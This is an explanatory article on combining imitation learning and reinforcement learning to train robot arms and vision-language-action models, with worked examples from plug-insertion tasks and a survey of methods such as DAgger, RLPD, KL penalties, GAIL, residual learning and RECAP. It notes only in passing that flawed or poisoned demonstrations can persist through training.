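# Combining reinforcement learning and imitation learning in robot training, and the effect of poisoned demonstrations

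## What do imitation learning and reinforcement learning each give a robot?

In robot learning, a robot acquires a skill from data instead of following motions that an engineer specified in advance. Training produces a policy, which is a function (usually a neural network) that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The two main training methods are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or another controller doing the task. In reinforcement learning, the robot practises the task, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and shifts towards behaviour that earned more reward. Many robots are now trained with both methods, so an attacker can try to corrupt the training in more than one place.

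The case for robot learning is that the world varies too much for a robot to have an accurate model of every object and place it will meet, as Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020) write in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*.

### One task: putting a plug into a socket

In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to pick a plug off a table and push it into a power strip. Each observation consisted of images from three cameras and sensor readings of the gripper's opening, the hand's speed and the forces on the hand. Ten times a second, the policy turned the latest observation into an action, here a small commanded movement. An attempt, or episode, ended when the plug was in or after 200 steps (twenty seconds).

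An observation rarely includes everything that matters. For example, the gripper may hide the prongs. Kroemer and colleagues note that a formalism with hidden variables would describe most robot problems better, but is uncommon because it is hard to solve. Most researchers instead treat the observation as if it were the full situation.

The reward is a number that the robot receives after each step. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, who trained robots at the company Physical Intelligence to insert chargers and Ethernet connectors, used about the simplest one possible: a person marks each attempt at its end, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The return adds up the rewards of an episode and counts later ones for less:

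return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward after the first step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set γ to 0.97 in their plug experiments in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. At that setting, inserting the plug on the 54th step yields a return of about 0.20, roughly four times the return of about 0.05 for inserting it on the 99th.

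Nobody knows the return until the episode is over, so most reinforcement learning systems for robots train a second network, the critic, to predict it. A critic can estimate V, the expected return from a situation if the robot follows its policy, or Q, the expected return if the robot first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. Q − V is the advantage of that action. Suppose the prongs are resting on the plastic rim, two millimetres to the left of the holes, and V is 0.5. Sliding right, with a Q of 0.7, has an advantage of +0.2, while pressing down harder, with a Q of 0.2, has an advantage of −0.3. Training should make pressing down harder rarer in that situation.

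### Learning by copying

The commonest way to record a demonstration is teleoperation. A person steers the robot through the task with a set of controls while a computer logs the camera images, the robot's state and the commands, as Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes. Behaviour cloning then treats the log as an ordinary supervised learning problem: predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. With N recorded steps, each a pair of observation oᵢ and action aᵢ, a common loss is

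L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

where π_θ is the policy and θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. If the demonstrator moved the hand 4 millimetres and the network predicts 3, that step adds a squared error of 1. Where the actions are a short list of options, such as opening or closing the gripper, the loss can count mismatches, or penalise the network for giving the demonstrated option a low probability.

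This formula has no reward, and the robot doesn't have to move while the network trains. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes these as the main attractions, because it is often easy to show a task but hard to write a reward for it, and training without exploration tends to be more stable. The recordings are expensive because each one ties up a robot and an operator, and Potter believes only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful.

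Behaviour cloning also produces most of today's general-purpose robot policies. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which is to start from a model that already handles images and text, add a module that produces actions, and train the whole model on demonstrations with a cloning loss. Xu and colleagues started from a VLA called π0.6, which outputs a "chunk" of 50 actions at a time, enough for one second of movement. VLAs learn from up to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, but Xu and colleagues observe that the quality and coverage of those demonstrations limit how well the model does any one task.

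### How small errors compound

A cloned policy never copies the demonstrator perfectly. If it errs on 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting through all 200 steps of the plug task without an error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

A single error doesn't necessarily ruin an attempt, but it can put the robot in a situation the demonstrations don't cover. If the demonstrator always brought the plug down cleanly over the holes, the recordings contain no image of prongs stuck on the rim, so the network has no example of what to do there. Its next action is more likely to be wrong, which takes the robot further from anything in the data, a problem roboticists call compounding error.

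Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the policy's error rate in the situations that the demonstrator visited. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) the demonstrator's, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition for the square. The first error comes at step t with a probability of roughly ε, and a policy that is lost from then on pays for all the remaining steps. Adding this up over t gives about εT²/2 when errors are rare. At one error in 10,000 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 4 over 200 steps and 16 over 400, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the allowance. (At a 1% error rate and 200 steps the formula gives 400, more than the 200 that an attempt can cost in total, so there the bound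 is no guarantee at all.)

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cloned a human player steering a kart around a video game track. Adding laps brought no improvement because the laps were similar and did not teach the policy to recover. In a second game, the demonstrator always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy often got stuck when it was right next to one.

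Their remedy was DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The first policy learns from demonstrations. It then controls the robot while the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. The new pairs join the old data, a new policy trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. For the plug, the dataset would soon include situations where the prongs are caught on the rim, along with the movement that frees them. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. The bound improves to J(π*) + uTε, where ε is now measured in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to J if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the worst a wrong action can do is bump the plug against the rim, u is small, but if it can knock the plug off the table, u is large and the advantage over plain cloning can disappear.

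Foster and colleagues later proved that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth without further help from the expert. Their result requires a loss based on the logarithm of the probability given to the demonstrated action, one network for all time steps, and a consistent demonstrator whom that network can match. It also relies on the learner reproducing the demonstrator's choices exactly most of the time, which is realistic when choosing from a list of options but not for movements measured in fractions of a millimetre. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though disturbances die out by themselves and the demonstrator is smooth and predictable. This result covers learners whose policies are also smooth and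 pick one action at a time with no more than a fixed amount of randomness.

That is a worst case, and common practice seems to avoid it. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that executing actions in chunks prevents exponential growth in error when the system is stable without feedback from the policy, as an arm with a good position controller roughly is. For systems without this stability, they showed that adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording helps, because the data then include small deviations and the demonstrator's corrections.

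### Learning by practice

Reinforcement learning drops the demonstrator from the objective. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E denotes the average over many attempts with policy π. (J now measures reward, so higher is better.) Because the attempts come from the policy's own behaviour, the robot trains on the situations that its own errors produce.

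The usual method on real arms alternates between two updates. For a recorded step with observation o, action a, reward r and next observation o′, the critic reduces the squared difference between its estimate Q(o, a) and the target r + γQ(o′, a′), where a′ is the policy's next action. The policy then shifts towards actions with a higher Q. After a first success, the critic's estimate for the final push moves towards 1. Later updates carry that value back to earlier steps, giving 0.97 for the step before, 0.94 for the one before that, and so on. The recorded steps are stored in a replay buffer, from which the algorithm draws its training batches, so one lucky insertion can be used in many updates. The buffer can also hold steps that a person or an older policy produced.

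Reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, which the robot receives only on completing the task, depends on a first success. Every failed attempt scores zero, whether the plug ended up a millimetre from the socket or on the floor. If a task required ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, a robot choosing at random would succeed about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). At twenty seconds each, a million attempts would take about eight months of continuous motion. Real insertion is easier than this example in one way, since many paths lead into the socket, but it also takes far more than ten steps.

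Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on real robots with their system, HIL-SERL. Without demonstrations or human corrections, it scored 0% on all three tasks they tried: inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard panel and flipping an object in a pan. An engineer could instead give partial reward, say for bringing the plug closer to the socket, but the team found that such rewards take time to design, have to be redone for each task and are sometimes not feasible.

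Practice is also harder on a physical robot than in simulation. Each attempt takes time and wears out parts, and a person or machine has to put the plug back afterwards. Xu and colleagues ran between 400 and 1,000 episodes per task, with a person judging each one. Liu and colleagues list what goes wrong in training: the arm gets stuck hovering around one spot, an inaccurate critic keeps sending it away from the target, or it collides with an obstacle or jams. Engineers use a low-level controller to limit contact forces, which reduces the danger but doesn't make success more frequent.

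### Why engineers use both

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning compensate for each other's weaknesses. Demonstrations bring the robot close to the socket, where success is no longer extremely rare. Rewards then train it to depart from the demonstrations when another approach works better. Imitation alone only trains the robot to copy, and Mu and Su (2023) state in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* that an imitator cannot outperform its demonstrator.

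With 20 demonstrations to start from, a robot running the software in *SERL* (2024) learned to insert a peg in 19 minutes and then succeeded 100 times out of 100. Three other studies compared imitation with reward-driven practice on plugs and connectors:

| Study | Task | Imitation | Practice with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues (HIL-SERL) | Pick up and insert a USB connector | 26% | 100% |
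| Liu and colleagues | Insert a plug | 2 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Luo and colleagues (ReF-HIL) | Pick up and insert a plug | 5% | 91.7% |

The imitation policies in the first and third rows also learned from human corrections, as in DAgger, so a lack of recovery examples cannot fully explain their low scores. Inconsistent or clumsy corrections are probably part of the reason.

Speed gains are the clearest sign of a robot exceeding its teacher. Liu and colleagues deliberately gave their robot a roundabout 99-step demonstration, and the trained policy finished in 54 steps. In Xu and colleagues' Ethernet task, half of the trained policy's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. When a first push failed, the policy kept pressing and wiggled the connector, which no demonstrator had done. The trained policies are faster because discounting makes an earlier success worth more.

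Combining imitation learning and reinforcement learning does not guarantee a good result. HIL-SERL uses demonstrations, corrections and reward, yet in the ReF-HIL comparison it never inserted the plug, while another method starting from the same 20 demonstrations reached 91.7%. This does not contradict HIL-SERL's earlier score of 100%, which came from different robots, tasks and training schedules. The results do suggest that much depends on how the algorithm uses the demonstrations.

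## How can demonstrations be built into reinforcement learning?

Demonstrations can be used to set a policy's starting weights, fill part of its replay buffer, add a term to its loss, define its reward, or train a fixed policy that runs alongside the learned one. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2016 and 2023, and newer systems mostly recombine them. The choice of method affects how quickly a robot learns and how long the demonstrations, including any wrong ones, influence the policy.

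### Cloning first, then practising

The simplest combination runs the two methods one after the other:

1. Train the policy by behaviour cloning on the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task with that policy, adding some randomness to its actions, and record the rewards.
3. Update the policy to raise its expected return, then go back to step 2.

The cloned policy can be a useful starting point for reinforcement learning even if it usually fails. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, gave a simulated five-fingered hand 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks. The cloned policies usually failed. The one for hammering, for example, often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. They were still a better start than random movement, which never earned a reward on three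 of the four tasks when the reward came only on completion.

Steps 2 and 3 do not use the demonstrations. After step 1, the demonstrations directly influence the policy only through the network's weights, and every update can overwrite that influence. Their indirect influence probably lasts longer, because the starting policy determines which situations the robot visits first and therefore what data it trains on next.

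Reinforcement learning sometimes overwrites a policy learned from demonstrations almost at once. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack blocks. Cloning alone built a three-block tower in 1% of attempts, and reinforcement learning starting from the cloned policy did no better. They write that the pretrained weights were "destroyed in the very first epoch" because the policy had been pretrained but the critic had not.

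Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues call this unlearning in *XQCfD* (2026). A critic with random weights gives random estimates. Suppose the plug is right above the holes, and the untrained critic estimates Q as 0.3 for lifting the plug and 0.1 for pushing it in. The cloned policy correctly pushes, but the first updates shift it towards lifting. By the time the critic has improved, the policy may no longer reach the socket often enough to earn rewards.

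### Keeping demonstrations in the replay buffer

Engineers can store a person's demonstrations in the replay buffer in the same form as the robot's own experience: observation, action, reward, next observation. Unlike cloning, this requires a reward for each demonstrated step. With a sparse reward that is easy, since the last step of a successful demonstration gets a 1 and all the others get a 0. The critic can then train on successes before the robot has achieved any.

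An early version came from video games. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, tested an algorithm called DQfD on 42 Atari games. It has no separate policy network and simply picks the action with the highest Q. Before playing, it trains on the human demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates. A demonstration shows only one action in each situation, however, so the network's estimates for all the other actions have no data behind them and may be far too high. DQfD corrects this with an extra loss:

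J_E = max over a of [Q(o, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(o, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero only when the demonstrated action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by at least 0.8. If its Q-value is 1.0 and the best alternative's is 0.5, the loss is 0.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.3. DQfD adds this loss to two ordinary critic losses, one-step and ten-step, and a penalty on large weights.

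During play, DQfD overwrites its own oldest steps with new experience but never overwrites the demonstrations. The buffer is also prioritised, so steps where the critic's error is large come up more often, and demonstrated steps get a priority bonus. On the hardest games, such as *Pitfall* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, demonstrations took up a growing share of the training batches. DQfD beat the best human demonstration in 14 of the 42 games, while pure cloning fell short of the human player in every one.

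Vecerik, Hester and colleagues adapted the idea to robot arms in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017), calling the method DDPGfD. Their tasks included inserting a peg, a cable and a springy plastic clip. The demonstrations stay in the buffer permanently and again receive a priority bonus. They affect training only through the buffer, because DDPGfD has no cloning phase or margin loss. For each task, a person guided an arm by hand through 100 demonstrations, which took 10 to 15 minutes.

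In simulation, a single demonstration was enough to learn the clip task, and the trained policies usually took between a quarter and half as many steps as the demonstrators. In two runs on a real arm, DDPGfD with a sparse reward learned faster than the same algorithm with an engineered reward and no demonstrations. In early simulations that rewarded the arm simply for bringing the plug closer to its goal, the plug got stuck against the outside of the socket, and the arm never explored around the opening.

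Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, simplified the recipe. Their algorithm, RLPD, keeps the demonstrations in one buffer and the robot's experience in another. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw half of the batch from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own experience.
2. For each recorded step, compute the usual critic target, r + γQ(o′, a′), taking as Q the lowest estimate from one or two critics picked at random out of ten.
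3. Move all the critics towards the target.
4. Move the policy towards actions with a higher average Q.

RLPD has no pretraining and no term that rewards imitation, but it needs layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic. This caps the critic's estimates, so actions missing from the data can't receive unrealistically high values. With only 22 human demonstrations on a set of simulated hand tasks, RLPD beat earlier methods. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of those tasks.

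RLPD fills half of each batch with demonstrations, however much data the robot has collected. Twenty demonstrations of 100 steps make 2,000 steps. Once the robot has recorded 50,000 steps of its own, RLPD samples each demonstrated step 25 times as often as each of the robot's. Sampling evenly from a single shared buffer would fill only about 4% of each batch with demonstrations. Ball and colleagues found that the exact share mattered little, but that half was the best compromise between speed, steadiness and final performance. *SERL*, the software that learned peg insertion in 19 minutes, uses the same split.

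Two other papers describe a drawback of keeping old data. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises RLPD for picking steps at random, regardless of whether they still help the current policy. *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2021) adapted DDPGfD to industrial insertion and never deleted a step. It notes that early data resembles the current policy's behaviour less and less as training goes on.

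In all these buffer methods, demonstrations influence training until it ends. In DDPGfD and RLPD they do so through the critic, which learns from the results of demonstrated actions without assuming those actions were right. The policy can still choose another action with a higher Q-value. The update rule implies that a wrong reward attached to a demonstration could distort the critic as much as a wrong action distorts a cloned policy, though no experiment above tested this.

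### Adding an imitation term to the loss

Another option is to keep rewarding imitation during practice. Rajeswaran and colleagues did this because cloning alone wasted information. The demonstrations showed how to hit the nail, but the robot couldn't use that part until it had learned to hold the hammer properly. Their method, DAPG, starts from a cloned policy and then updates its weights in the direction

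g = Σ over the robot's steps of ∇ln π(a|o) · A(o, a) + Σ over demonstrated steps of ∇ln π(a|o) · w

where π(a|o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after observation o, and ∇ln π(a|o) is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely. The first sum is ordinary reinforcement learning, driven by the advantage A. The second sum makes all demonstrated actions more likely, with the strength

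w = 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × (largest advantage among the robot's recent steps)

where k counts the rounds of training. The factor 0.95ᵏ makes the demonstrations fade. It falls to about half after 14 rounds and 1% after 90.

On a simulated task of moving a ball to a target, DAPG reached a 90% success rate after 52 rounds, equivalent to 5.77 hours of robot time. By then, the imitation term had fallen to about 7% of its initial strength. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations needed 98 hours on the same task, even with a carefully engineered reward.

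A fixed schedule ignores the quality of a demonstration. *SCAPE* (2021) criticises decaying weights because a smaller weight still pulls the policy towards the bad parts of a demonstration, and because nobody knows in advance how fast the weight should fall.

Nair and colleagues had proposed a more selective rule, the Q-filter. The policy imitates a demonstrated action only where the critic's estimate for it is higher than for the policy's own choice:

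L = Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖² × [1 if Q(oᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(oᵢ, π(oᵢ)), otherwise 0]

Suppose a demonstrator pressed down harder when the prongs caught on the rim, and the critic estimates a Q of 0.2 for that action. The filter drops this step from the imitation loss if the policy now slides right, with a Q of 0.7, but keeps it if the policy chooses an action with a Q of 0.1. Imitation therefore ends at a different time in each situation, and can resume if the critic's estimates change. The demonstrations also stay in a separate buffer and make up 128 of the 1,152 steps in each batch, so the critic continues to learn from them after the filter has switched imitation off.

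With 100 demonstrations, this method built three-block towers in 99% of attempts, compared with 1% for cloning. Removing the imitation term made the results worse on every task tested. Without it, the arm learned the three-block task about half as fast. On the four-block task, it stacked one more block and then stopped, apparently because adding another risked knocking over blocks already earning reward. The filter sped up learning on three blocks but gave mixed results on taller towers.

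The Q-filter depends on the critic's accuracy. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) tried a version of it and got worse results than with a smoothly declining weight. The paper suggests that the critic's errors early in training and the abrupt switching between imitating and not imitating may explain this. *SCAPE* uses the filter but also reports that this switching can keep the policy from settling.

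### Penalising distance from the cloned policy

Instead of comparing the policy with individual demonstrations, an algorithm can compare it with a whole earlier policy, the reference policy, which is often the cloned one. For each observation, the aim is to maximise

(average advantage under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the average of ln(π(a|o) / π_ref(a|o)) over actions drawn from π, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

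π_new(a|o) = π_ref(a|o) × exp(A(o, a) / β) / Z(o)

where Z(o) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(advantage / β). To see why, substitute π_new into the objective, which then becomes β ln Z(o) − β × KL(π ‖ π_new). The policy can't change the first part, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π_new. Palenicek and colleagues write the formula with Q instead of A. This gives the same policy, because V is the same for every action and disappears into Z.

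β is the price of departing from the reference policy. A high β permits a departure only for a large gain in expected reward, and a low β permits it for a small one. Suppose that, with the prongs on the rim, the reference policy presses down 90% of the time and slides right 10% of the time, and that Q is 0.2 for pressing and 0.7 for sliding. At β = 1, the probability of sliding rises only to 15%. At β = 0.25 it rises to 45%, and at β = 0.1 to 94%.

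The formula also implies that the demonstrations behind the reference policy keep influencing the new policy as long as the penalty applies. An action with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however good it is. If the reference policy slid right once in a million times, the new policy would do so only about once in 7,000, even at β = 0.1. Developers can weaken this influence by making the latest policy the new reference after each round. The advantages from successive rounds then add up in the exponent and can eventually outweigh the original preferences. These results follow from the formula, which a real network only approximates.

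Palenicek and colleagues built XQCfD to prevent unlearning, mainly through this penalty. The algorithm clones a policy from the demonstrations, pretrains the critic on them, keeps the policy near the cloned one with a constant β, and fills half of each batch with demonstrations. They tested it on 11 simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, using 200 expert demonstrations for most of them.

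XQCfD lost little or none of the cloned policy's skill when practice began. On a set of simulated hand tasks, the algorithms it was compared with first lost that skill and then took 100,000 to a million steps to regain it. Without the KL penalty, XQCfD completely unlearned 6 of the 11 tasks and never recovered. The cloned policy rarely succeeded on the other five, so there was little skill to lose.

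Lower values of β led to a larger drop in performance at the start of practice but more improvement later, and a weak cloned policy improved only when β was low. On the hardest task, stacking three blocks, XQCfD was the only algorithm that ever succeeded, but it improved on the cloned policy by only 10%.

A KL penalty can also preserve behaviour that nobody demonstrated. In situations the demonstrations don't cover, an ordinary cloned network still outputs some action, which may be arbitrary, and the penalty keeps the new policy close to that action. XQCfD uses a network design that falls back on nearly random actions in unfamiliar situations, which leaves the policy free to explore there. It clearly helped on 6 of the 11 tasks. The experiments used only expert demonstrations, so they don't show how the penalty works with bad ones.

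### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

The methods so far assume that someone has supplied a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works one out from the demonstrations, by looking for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be the best choice. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the widely used maximum-entropy version. If actions have predictable effects, it assumes that a demonstrator produces a sequence of actions τ with a probability that grows exponentially with its return:

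p(τ) ∝ exp(r(o₀, a₀) + γr(o₁, a₁) + γ²r(o₂, a₂) + …)

A sequence whose return is higher by 1 is then about 2.7 times as likely. Training adjusts the reward function r to make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on that reward.

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations equally well. Replacing r with r + γΦ(o′) − Φ(o), where Φ is any function of the situation, leaves the best policy unchanged. If Φ is higher near the socket, the new reward includes a bonus for approaching it. Demonstrations of someone inserting a plug can't show whether the person's goal was the insertion or the approach. This ambiguity makes no difference in the original setting, but it can once the robot or its surroundings change. Fu and colleagues therefore made the inferred reward depend only on the situation, not on the action. In simulated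 tests with altered surroundings, policies trained on that reward still worked where earlier methods failed.

Inverse reinforcement learning is slow if each revision of the reward requires training a new policy. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that, without limits on the reward function, the whole procedure amounts to finding a policy that visits the same situations and takes the same actions as the demonstrator, equally often. Their method, GAIL, pursues that match directly. It trains a second network, the discriminator D, to estimate the probability that a given step came from the robot's policy rather than from a demonstration:

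1. Record attempts with the current policy.
2. Train D to tell the policy's steps from the demonstrated ones.
3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward −ln D(o, a).
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on these rewards, and return to step 1.

If D gives a 90% probability that a step came from the policy, the reward is about 0.1; if it gives 50%, the reward is about 0.7. The policy therefore gets more reward as it becomes harder to distinguish from the demonstrator. Straying from the demonstrated path lowers the policy's later reward, which is why Ho and Ermon regard compounding error as less of a problem here than in behaviour cloning.

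Demonstrations keep their full influence throughout GAIL training, because every update of the discriminator uses them. GAIL has no separate task reward that could favour departing from the demonstrations, so flawed demonstrations lead to a flawed policy, as *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) points out. The discriminator is of no use after training, because when the policy perfectly matches the demonstrations, it outputs 1/2 for every step, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, and so no longer distinguishes good actions from bad. With a reward obtained by inverse reinforcement learning, engineers could delete the demonstrations and still train new robots, but any error in the reward would presumably carry over to each of them.

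### Learning a correction on top

Residual learning leaves the existing policy untouched and trains a second one to adjust its output:

action = π_base(o) + π_res(o)

At each step, the base policy outputs a movement, the residual policy π_res adds a correction, and the robot carries out the sum. Reinforcement learning updates only π_res. If the base policy moves the plug straight down but half a millimetre too far left, π_res only has to learn a small shift to the right, which is much easier than learning the whole insertion.

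The earliest versions of residual reinforcement learning used no demonstrations. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), engineers wrote the base controller by hand. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) improved hand-designed and planning-based controllers on six simulated tasks, including some with sparse rewards that reinforcement learning alone could not solve. Researchers later used cloned policies as the base, and *Res-HIL* (2026) describes several of these systems. One of them, ResiP, freezes a cloned policy that outputs chunks of actions and adds a correction at every step, so the robot can react in the middle of a chunk. Another, Policy Decorator, limits the size of the correction. *Res-HIL* also learns from people who step in where the base policy fails.

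In residual learning, demonstrations influence the robot for as long as it is in use, because the policy cloned from them (the base policy) contributes to every movement. Further training can cancel a bad habit in the base policy only if the residual policy learns the opposite correction. A limit on the size of the correction can prevent it from cancelling the habit completely. For example, if the base policy wrongly moves the robot 4 millimetres to the left and the correction can be at most 2 millimetres, the robot still moves at least 2 millimetres the wrong way. However, the limit also prevents an untrained residual policy from ruining a good base policy.

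### Which combination learns fastest?

The original papers used different tasks, robots and numbers of demonstrations, so their results say little about which method is best. Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov (2026), in *Rainbow-DemoRL*, ran the main candidates, and many combinations of them, under the same conditions. They sorted the methods into three groups:

- using demonstrations directly during practice, either as half of each batch or through an imitation term
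- starting from a pretrained policy, with or without a pretrained critic
- keeping a frozen cloned policy whose actions the robot can correct, blend with its own or choose outright

The tests covered five combinations of robot arm and task in simulation, with tasks that involved picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. The score was the area under the curve of success rate over time, relative to reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Both fast learning and good final performance raise this score.

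Bhatt and colleagues added components one at a time and found that using demonstrations directly helped most. Cloning was the only form of pretraining that helped consistently. More elaborate methods that also pretrained the critic often slowed learning, because they tend to produce value estimates that are too low, and practice first has to correct them. The best combination overall filled half of each batch with demonstrations and started from a cloned policy with an untrained critic. On harder tasks, putting demonstrations in the batches helped less and the imitation term helped more.

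This seems to contradict XQCfD, where an untrained critic caused the unlearning. Differences between the experiments probably explain it. *Rainbow-DemoRL* gave robots rewards for partial progress, so a policy that lost its skill could regain it quickly, whereas XQCfD rewarded only complete success. *Rainbow-DemoRL* also used far more data, with 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations per task, all generated by a trained reinforcement learning policy. Its advice to leave the critic untrained may therefore not apply to a physical robot with 20 human demonstrations and a reward of 1 or 0 at the end.

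## How are large robot models trained with both?

Most of the methods above adjust a small network continually while the robot practises. A VLA has billions of weights, and updating them all continually takes too much computation and robot data for a few hours of practice. Developers have two main alternatives. They can let the robot practise for a while, then stop and retrain the whole model on the recordings, or they can freeze the large model and train a small network that adjusts its actions. The company Physical Intelligence published a method of the first kind, RECAP, in November 2025 and one of the second kind, RL tokens, in March 2026.

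### RECAP: labelling actions as good or bad

RECAP is short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used it to train a VLA to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Pretrain a critic, and then the VLA, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several kinds of robot.
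2. Fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of the target task.
3. Let the robot practise. People mark each episode as a success or a failure, and in some episodes an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
4. Retrain the critic on everything collected for the task so far, including the demonstrations.
5. Retrain the VLA on the same data, with a label on each action that marks it as good or bad, and return to step 3.

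In steps 4 and 5, both networks start again from their pretrained versions, not from the previous round's. Amin and colleagues found that this prevents drift. So whatever the robot learned in an earlier round carries over only through the recordings.

The reward counts time:

- 0 at the last step of a successful episode
- −C at the last step of a failed episode, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

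There is no discount factor, so the return from any point in a successful episode is minus the number of steps left. The critic learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. The returns are rescaled to between −1 and 0 because some tasks take much longer than others. The critic estimates only V, the value of a situation, and trains directly on the returns that the robot or demonstrator actually obtained. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a critic estimating Q would be better in theory, but found this one simple and reliable.

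To judge an action, RECAP compares the critic's estimates at the start and end of the next 50 steps, which is one second of movement:

A = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + V(one second later) − V(now)

Suppose the critic predicts that the robot needs 1,000 more steps, and one second (50 steps) later predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the later prediction is 980, the advantage is −30.

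The VLA then receives an extra text input, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and trains by imitation to predict the recorded action. It learns to reproduce bad actions as well as good ones, but associates the bad ones with the negative label. When the robot is working, the software supplies the positive label. This method lets the model learn from all the data, including failures. It also suits VLAs that generate movements by gradually refining random noise, because many reinforcement learning algorithms need the probability of an action, which these VLAs don't readily give.

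The source of the data determines how RECAP assigns the labels:

- **Pretraining demonstrations** get a positive label if their advantage exceeds a threshold, which the developers set for each task so that about 30% of the data passes.
- **Target-task demonstrations** always get a positive label in step 2, whatever the critic estimates. Amin and colleagues found that this worked slightly better.
- **The robot's own practice** gets a positive label above a threshold that about 40% of the data passes. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, only about 10% passes.
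- **Human corrections** always get a positive label, whatever the critic estimates.

In later rounds the critic relabels the accumulated data, and the only standing exception the paper describes is for corrections. The exception is based on the assumption that "human experts always provide good corrective actions". But the paper also says that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality, so a correction could be wrong and the critic would not relabel it.

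A small example shows why asking for positive actions improves the policy. Suppose that, with the prongs of a plug on the rim of the socket, the recorded robot pressed down 90% of the time and slid right 10% of the time. Every slide got a positive label, but only one press in ten did. Slides then make up 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.09), or 53%, of the positive actions, so a policy that always receives the positive label slides 53% of the time. The general formula is

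π_new(a|o) ∝ π_ref(a|o) × [π_ref(a|positive, o) / π_ref(a|o)]^β

where π_ref is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. At β = 1, this is just the policy with the positive label. At β = 2, the robot in the example would slide 92% of the time. A higher β here means a larger departure from the reference policy, the opposite of its effect in the KL penalty. RECAP omits the label from 30% of training examples so that the network learns both versions of the policy and developers can raise β afterwards, although high values can make the robot's motions too aggressive.

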